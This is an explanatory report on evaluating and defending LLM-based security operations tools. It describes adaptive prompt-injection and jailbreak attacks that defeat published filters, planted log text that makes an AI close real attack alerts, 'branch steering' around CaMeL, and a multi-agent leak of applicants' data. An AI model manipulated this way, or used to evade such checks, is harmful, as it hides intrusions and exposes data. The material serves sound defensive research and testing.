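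The paper describes single judgements as inflating success rates, but the drop in the rate when ten verdicts must agree doesn't show this on its own. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so requiring ten verdicts rejects some real successes along with the false ones. The paper also mentions an evaluation set of only ten prompts, in which one different result changes the success rate by 10 percentage points. Its clearest finding is that researchers need to report the judge's temperature and how many verdicts they required.

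Monteuuis and colleagues also recommend publishing a Wilson interval, a range of plausible rates that works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For example, GPT-6 Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against Tracebit's full set of traps, which gives a 95% interval of 49% to 94%.

### From refusals to security verdicts

All these studies concern refusals of harmful requests. Their percentages don't apply to a SOC, because companies train models specifically to refuse such requests, whereas "benign" is a normal and usually correct answer for an alert. But the statistical problems remain. Larsen's figure of 7.5% doesn't apply to malware verdicts, but a tester who runs each malware sample once faces the same uncertainty.

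Verdicts are easier to test than summaries in one respect. Testers who planted an attack know that it is hostile, so a simple program can check the verdict without an LLM judge. For a summary, someone has to decide whether it plays down the intrusion. If an LLM decides, any planted text quoted in the summary could influence that LLM too.

The choice of cases also affects how stable a system looks. In Larsen's tests, 89% of copyright requests had unstable labels, but none of the self-harm requests did, probably because the rules on copyright were less clear to the model. A security test made up of obvious attacks could make an LLM look more consistent than it would be on ambiguous alerts. Hostile and harmless items need separate stability figures, because *MARS* found verdicts less stable on malware than on benign programs in almost every combination it tested.

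### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The 300-trial calculation concerns the average failure rate, and it applies when testers draw items from the same mix that the system will face. Attackers look for the wordings most likely to succeed. Suppose one wording in 100,000 always gets a benign verdict. A test of 300 random wordings has a 99.7% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

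In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark but 96% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters designed to detect planted instructions. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

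These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack, including large computing budgets and access to the filters' confidence scores. But keeping a defence secret may not help much. Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. The researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

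Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defences. Collectively, they succeeded on every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence of safety. The result doesn't show that a typical human attacker is better than a program, because hundreds of people together put in far more varied effort. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can fail to break a defence but can't prove it robust.

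Later papers mostly support this earlier work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences built around a small Qwen model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful fixed attack on each one worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

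*RAISED* (2026) shows how to report an adaptive test that fails. The program searching for attacks on the paper's defence found none because it received no signal to help it improve. The paper doesn't present this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

Defences outside the model have held up better so far. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before sending it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. These attacks all came from one attacker that learned as it went, so they weren't independent trials, and the rule of three (3 divided by 15,000) can't be used to put the failure rate below 0.02%. Such a filter is less useful for verdicts,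 because a program that can find a known secret in a reply can't tell from the word "benign" whether the verdict is wrong.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knew about Progent could still use the ordinary attack, so the lower figure suggests that the tailored attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues used a small model and a single handwritten attack, and they say the result doesn't establish that the defence is robust.

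### How a stronger attacker changes the result

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They had 16 AI agents work together to find text that would make a model take an action unrelated to its task. The agents could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The unwanted actions were mostly harmless in themselves, so a model couldn't resist the attacks just by recognising danger.

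In the main comparison, Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts. The usual calculation would put the share of vulnerable scenarios below 3%, at 95% confidence. That estimate holds only for the attackers tested. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with the full budget.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections that Google puts around its models, so a finished product might resist more attacks. With only 100 scenarios, each percentage has a margin of error of several points. Neither limitation explains the difference between attackers, because both kinds of attacker targeted the same model in the same scenarios.

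A claim that a defence works can become outdated even if the defence never changes. A system that passed a test against last year's best attacking model needs to be tested again once attackers have a better model.

### Retesting after an update

Updates to the defence are another reason to test again. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the full attack in 1% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 6%, 3.8 Flash in 10% and Gemini 4 Argon in 66%. These differences are large enough that a result for one version is a poor guide to the next. A SOC also needs to retest after any change to the prompt, the tools, the hardware or the serving software, including changes made by a provider.

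Running the old and new versions on the same items makes a change easier to detect. Suppose a SOC tests both on 1,000 hostile items. The new version misses 20 that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed, so its miss rate is 1.5 percentage points higher. Random variation alone would change some verdicts, but about as many in each direction. If each of the 25 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. The SOC therefore has good evidence that the update made the system worse at catching hostile items.

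If the SOC can't keep the old version running, it needs saved results from before the update, ideally with several runs of each item to show how much the old version's answers varied from run to run. The test set also needs new attacks from time to time, because a product that its vendor has tuned to pass the same 1,000 items may still fail on others.

### Benchmarks for SOC models

Companies without their own test set may rely on public benchmarks. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews four: Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, Meta's CyberSOCEval and CyberSecEval 3, and the Rochester Institute of Technology's CTIBench. It concludes that none measures what matters most to defenders. The benchmarks test separate tasks, often as multiple-choice questions, whereas an analyst has to decide which of many alerts to investigate, what to look up and when to ask for help. They also don't measure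 how long a team takes to detect or contain an intrusion.

For *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran real malware in an isolated environment, recorded what it did in reports and wrote 609 questions about them. A model got credit only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. Models at the time answered 23% to 34% of the questions correctly, though newer models may do much better. The format allows precise scoring, but the model is given the relevant report and the question, both of which an analyst would normally have to find. Each report also has questions on eight topics. Because many questions share the same evidence, the 609 questions provide less evidence about a model's ability than 609 independent cases would.

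SentinelLABS also criticises the statistics behind many benchmark results, which come from a single run at temperature 0 with no measure of variation. ExCyTIn-Bench, which has agents investigate simulated attacks, gives an average score of 0.249 and a best score of 0.368 without confidence intervals. A buyer can't tell from those figures whether a slightly higher score reflects a better model or luck. Cisco Talos ran each of its 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting more than once, but on only one task.

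SentinelLABS also complains that benchmark makers use LLMs to evaluate LLMs, sometimes from the same company, but it overstates this when it says they all do. CyberSOCEval used Meta's models to draft questions, but security experts checked every question and a program scores the answers. SentinelLABS also belongs to a company that competes with Microsoft and with CrowdStrike, which helped create CyberSOCEval. Its main criticism is still sound, since readers can check that the benchmarks leave out response times.

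A test closer to real work would replay a whole intrusion among ordinary activity, several times, and record when the system first raised an alert and whether an analyst acted on it. Each replay counts as one case, however many log entries it contains. A company would need many different intrusions to support a claim about rare failures, and few companies could afford to build them alone.

### What laws and standards require

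Under *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, high-risk AI systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring performance, but sets no failure rate, number of trials or confidence level.

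The word "consistently" applies to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the article doesn't appear to require identical output from identical input. An LLM could word its explanations differently each time and still comply if its verdicts stayed accurate, but it might not comply if its accuracy fell after an update.

Companies have to supply the numbers themselves. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the compliance newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, points out that the "appropriate" level comes from the risk management required by Article 9 of the EU AI Act. Article 9 calls for testing against metrics chosen in advance, so a company can't pick a favourable measure after seeing the results, but it could still choose an undemanding one.

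*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and difficulties in applying them to machine learning. The analysis is meant to inform benchmarks, Commission guidelines and harmonised standards (technical standards that companies can follow to show that they meet an EU law). Setting one acceptable failure rate for all high-risk systems would make little sense, because they range from software that ranks job applicants to controls for a power grid. Standards could more easily specify how to test, for example by requiring companies to report the number of test cases, the runs per case and the kind of attacker.

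Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Many tools in a SOC won't count as high-risk, so the article won't cover them.

NIST's voluntary Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes results to aim for and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A company that follows the profile still has to choose a tolerated miss rate and work out how many trials it needs to test whether its defence meets that rate.

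## Limiting the harm of a wrong verdict

Any SOC that relies on AI will get some wrong verdicts, either by chance or because an attacker has manipulated the AI. The rest of the system has to limit the damage, for example by keeping serious alerts open and restricting what an agent can do. These measures take up analysts' time or make the AI less useful.

### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

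David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool for it.

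David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model and mentions the principle that when an LLM reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If this principle were applied strictly, a SOC's agent would lose the power to close alerts or disable accounts as soon as it read a log line written by an outsider. The Record reports that the person who proposed the idea acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

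One reply is that models are becoming harder to fool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their tests without any special defence. But they caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed, and that large-scale testing has found successful attacks against every leading model it covered. Another reply is that designers can stop a confused model from choosing an agent's actions. David C largely shares this view and cites an early design of this kind by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

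### Five rules

| Rule | Failure it limits |
|---|---|
| Keep attacker-written fields marked as evidence | The AI or a later program treats an intruder's words as instructions, or as a note from the company's staff |
| Treat refusals, cut-off inputs and invalid answers as unresolved | The software takes "no answer" to mean "nothing found" |
| Let the AI raise an alert's priority, but not close a serious alert alone | One wrong "benign" verdict hides an intrusion |
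| Give an agent only the permissions its task needs | A hijacked or mistaken agent disables accounts, leaks data or changes security settings |
| Record the inputs, model version and settings | Nobody can work out why the AI closed an alert, or which other alerts the same mistake affected |

In the log experiment, marking fields as data reduced attacks but didn't stop them. The marks are more reliable when ordinary software enforces them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels all the data an agent handles as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. Before the agent acts, a fixed program checks the labels and can block an email if untrusted text may have influenced the request to send it. The labels have to follow the data, so a summary of an attacker's log entry is also labelled untrusted.

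An unresolved alert needs a person responsible for it and a deadline. The software also needs to accept "insufficient evidence" as a verdict. Otherwise, the model has to label the alert "malicious" or "benign" even when there is too little evidence to decide.

Many agents can do useful work without permission to change anything. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a university's security operations centre that could search logs and look up addresses but couldn't close tickets, disable accounts or alter any system. When an investigation went wrong, it wasted time but did no direct damage, though a wrong report could still mislead the analyst who read it.

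For agents that need to act, *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) separates proposing an action from approving it and carrying it out. The agent proposes the action, a policy program approves or rejects that exact request, and another program carries it out. If the agent changes the recipient of an approved email, the last program blocks it. In a SOC, approval to disconnect one laptop would not let the agent disconnect a server. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the design cut the success rate of attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. The design cannot detect when an action that the policy allows is the wrong one.

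Good records help a SOC correct related mistakes. If a false entry in a threat feed misled the AI for a week, investigators can use the records to find and reopen every alert in which the AI retrieved that entry. David C also advises logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining an attack may cause some before succeeding.

### Ten attacks among 1,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, ten of which come from real attacks. Planted text makes the AI close 30% of the real ones, so three disappear from the analysts' queue. The SOC then adds a fixed rule that keeps some alerts open whatever the AI concludes, such as those involving an administrator's account. If the rule covers eight of the ten attacks, an attack disappears only when the AI closes it and the rule doesn't cover it. The expected number of lost attacks is:

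10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6

This calculation assumes that the AI is no more likely to close the two uncovered attacks than the other eight. An attacker who knows the rule could concentrate on attacks it doesn't cover. If the AI closed both uncovered attacks, the SOC would miss two attacks instead of 0.6. The rule should also rely on facts that an outsider can't easily write, such as which computer an alert concerns, because planted text could otherwise defeat both the AI and the rule.

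The rule also holds some harmless alerts. If it holds 5% of the 990, people have to read about 50 alerts that the AI might otherwise have closed, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a similar arrangement in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. When an LLM could close alerts freely, it removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks. That share rose when attackers wrote cover stories into the fields they controlled.

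Canale then built a system that applied a fixed policy first. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close others only when it was highly confident. Of the attacks the system detected, 80% reached analysts whatever the model's verdict. The model decided what to do with the other 25 and wrongly closed none. An adaptive attacker targeted seven of them and failed each time.

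These samples are small. If the trials were independent, 25 successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence, and seven in a row with a rate of up to 35%. In three new simulations, the model erased four attacks.

Limiting the LLM's power to close alerts can't help with attacks that never produce an alert. In the main test, the complete system detected 61% of all attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. It missed the other 39% for reasons other than the LLM's verdicts. In the new simulations, it detected 57%. It detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning the system.

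A SOC can also require stronger evidence before the AI closes an alert, as Tsegai and colleagues did in the design that missed 3.1% of attack alerts. Even so, they present the design as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, the Google and ETH Zurich design, divides an agent's work between two LLMs. The planning LLM writes a short program based on the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, without seeing any data the tools return. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the program passes the text to the second LLM, which has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check a security policy before each tool call.

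Suppose an analyst asks an agent to find the log entries for an alert and email a summary to the engineer on duty. The planning LLM writes a program that searches the logs, has a second LLM write the summary and sends it to the engineer. If a log entry contains an instruction to send the company's passwords to an outsider, the instruction could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't add another email, because the planning LLM finished the program before either model read the entry.

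*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites the original result that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's plan has to cover everything the agent might find, which is difficult when one discovery should lead to another. SOC investigations often work this way, so CaMeL may lower their completion rate by more than it did in AgentDojo.

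Peters-Gill and colleagues found CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In one test, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent had the data summarised without obeying the instruction, then included the summary in its orders to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately.

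Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benefit varied greatly because, without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the strongest two. Better models may therefore lose less performance with this kind of protection.

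FIDES is less strict, hiding a tool's result from the planning model only when reading it would restrict what the agent could do next. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues found that it also completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o than a basic agent under enforced policies. With the policy checks turned off, attacks could succeed against every design they tested, including FIDES. *APPA* (2026), a more recent design, checks each tool call before it runs and each result before the model receives it. It also lets an agent read risky data in a separate branch, so that the main agent keeps its permissions.

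These designs restrict an agent's actions, but untrusted data can still lead it to choose the wrong permitted action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could display a fake cookie notice, so that the agent clicked on an advertisement when it tried to dismiss the notice. The researchers call this "branch steering".

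A SOC would have the same problem if its plan were "close the alert if the scan was authorised, and otherwise escalate it". A false note in the log could lead the second LLM to classify the scan as authorised, and the agent would then close the alert while still following its plan. The SOC could prevent this by checking authorisation in a record that outsiders can't write to, or by using a plan that never closes serious alerts.

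### Variation inside a fixed process

Separating instructions from data doesn't stop a model's answers from varying. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, October 2026) proposes allowing this variation within one part of a process and checking the result before it can affect anything else. The paper calls the bounded part a "Deterministic Envelope".

Before the LLM starts, the organisation records the starting data, prompt, model version, settings and permissions, and decides what an acceptable result must contain. The LLM can then take different routes on different runs, but its output remains a draft until an exit check either accepts it or keeps it out of the official record. The LLM can't change the conditions of the check, but it can request help if it lacks evidence or permission.

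The proposal treats two results, y and y′, as equivalent if:

π(y) = π(y′)

Here π picks out the properties that matter to the next step. For an alert, these might be the verdict, the affected computer and the recommended action. Two reports that agree on all three would be equivalent even if their wording differed. A report that recommended disconnecting a laptop would not be equivalent to one that recommended doing nothing.

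In a SOC, an exit check could confirm that the model received the whole file, gave a valid label and cited log entries that exist. It could also hold any "benign" verdict on a serious alert until a person had reviewed it. But a false "benign" verdict on a minor alert could still pass the check. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that an exit check covers only the properties it tests. If checking an answer is as hard as producing it, the check amounts to human judgement.

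They therefore suggest accepting results automatically mainly when they are easy to check and reverse. For actions that are hard to check and impossible to undo, they recommend human approval or not using an LLM at all. Closing an alert falls in between, because analysts can reopen it but can't take back the time an intruder has gained.

Mandl and colleagues developed the idea for software development and illustrate it with a change to a payment program. They haven't tested whether it reduces mistakes or how much work it adds. If a second LLM performs the exit check, the result of that check can vary too.

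### How people review an AI's verdicts

These arrangements all leave some decisions to people, who may be too slow. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said automation is essential because systems produce billions of alerts a day. That is a strong argument against having people read every alert, but a weaker one against the rule in the example, which gives people about 50 more alerts to review out of 1,000.

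AI can also make each review faster. In the university SOC, one frequent user of the assistant closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 without it. Another took 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimated 10 to 20. A third took 20.6 minutes, no faster than that analyst's estimate for complex tickets. Banstola and colleagues put the overall saving at 30% to 50%, but the times without AI are the analysts' own estimates, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant.

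People also miss attacks. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that its AI agent detected 97.1% of real attacks, and that experienced analysts typically detect 85% to 90% under time pressure. The human figure comes from general operational data, not from analysts judging the same cases. A less accurate reviewer can still help if they catch attacks the AI misses.

Reviewers who can see the AI's verdict may repeat its mistakes. To test this, Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI, and another saw a Microsoft agent's verdicts and explanations. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works at Microsoft, changed some of its verdicts to wrong ones.

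When the AI wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without AI. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect; 54% of analysts with AI misjudged the harmless emails, compared with 48% of those without it. The analysts with AI also spent 53% more time on each malicious email. They evidently checked the AI's "malicious" verdicts more carefully than its "harmless" ones.

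Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it considers harmless, as Microsoft's product already does. Analysts usually agree with those verdicts, and automatic closure saves them a lot of time. Assuming the agent makes no mistakes, analysts with automatic closure found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. The figure fell to 5.0 times if the agent missed 20% of malicious emails and 20% of its "malicious" verdicts were wrong, and to 3.1 times if malicious emails also made up 20% of the total instead of about 12%.

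This is a reasonable case for automatic closure when a SOC has far more reported emails than it can read, but it is weaker for serious alerts. Although 46% of the analysts missed the attack, the other 54% overruled the AI and caught it. They could not have done so if the software had already closed the email.

The same figures show how much the example's fixed rule depends on its reviewers. Of the three attacks that the AI calls benign, the rule keeps an average of 2.4 open. If analysts see the AI's verdict and perform as they did in Bono's trial, they will find:

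2.4 × 0.54 = 1.3

If they judge the alerts without seeing the verdict, they will find:

2.4 × 0.83 = 2.0

Network alerts may be easier or harder to judge than emails, so a SOC would need to measure its own rates.

The university study doesn't show that analysts would catch a wrong "benign" verdict. Analysts weren't simply approving the AI's reports, since they reused at least some of its text on 91% of 108 tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. However, the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. They changed only "uncertain" or "malicious" verdicts, mostly to "benign". Nobody independently checked the 38 "benign" verdicts, so they may all have been right.

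The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so SOCs can try to reduce it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations help when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase over-reliance.

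In the university SOC, analysts were reluctant to use the assistant until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They could check the screenshots quickly, and the text-only model couldn't have invented them. One analyst also caught a made-up web domain in a report by asking the assistant where the domain had come from.

A SOC could combine these ideas by giving reviewers the AI's evidence but hiding its verdict until they have recorded their own. This would keep some of the time savings, but the evidence might be incomplete. On 12 of the 108 tickets, the assistant's searches returned no results and analysts had to add details about the device, user or network traffic. For serious alerts, reviewers therefore need time and access to search the logs themselves.
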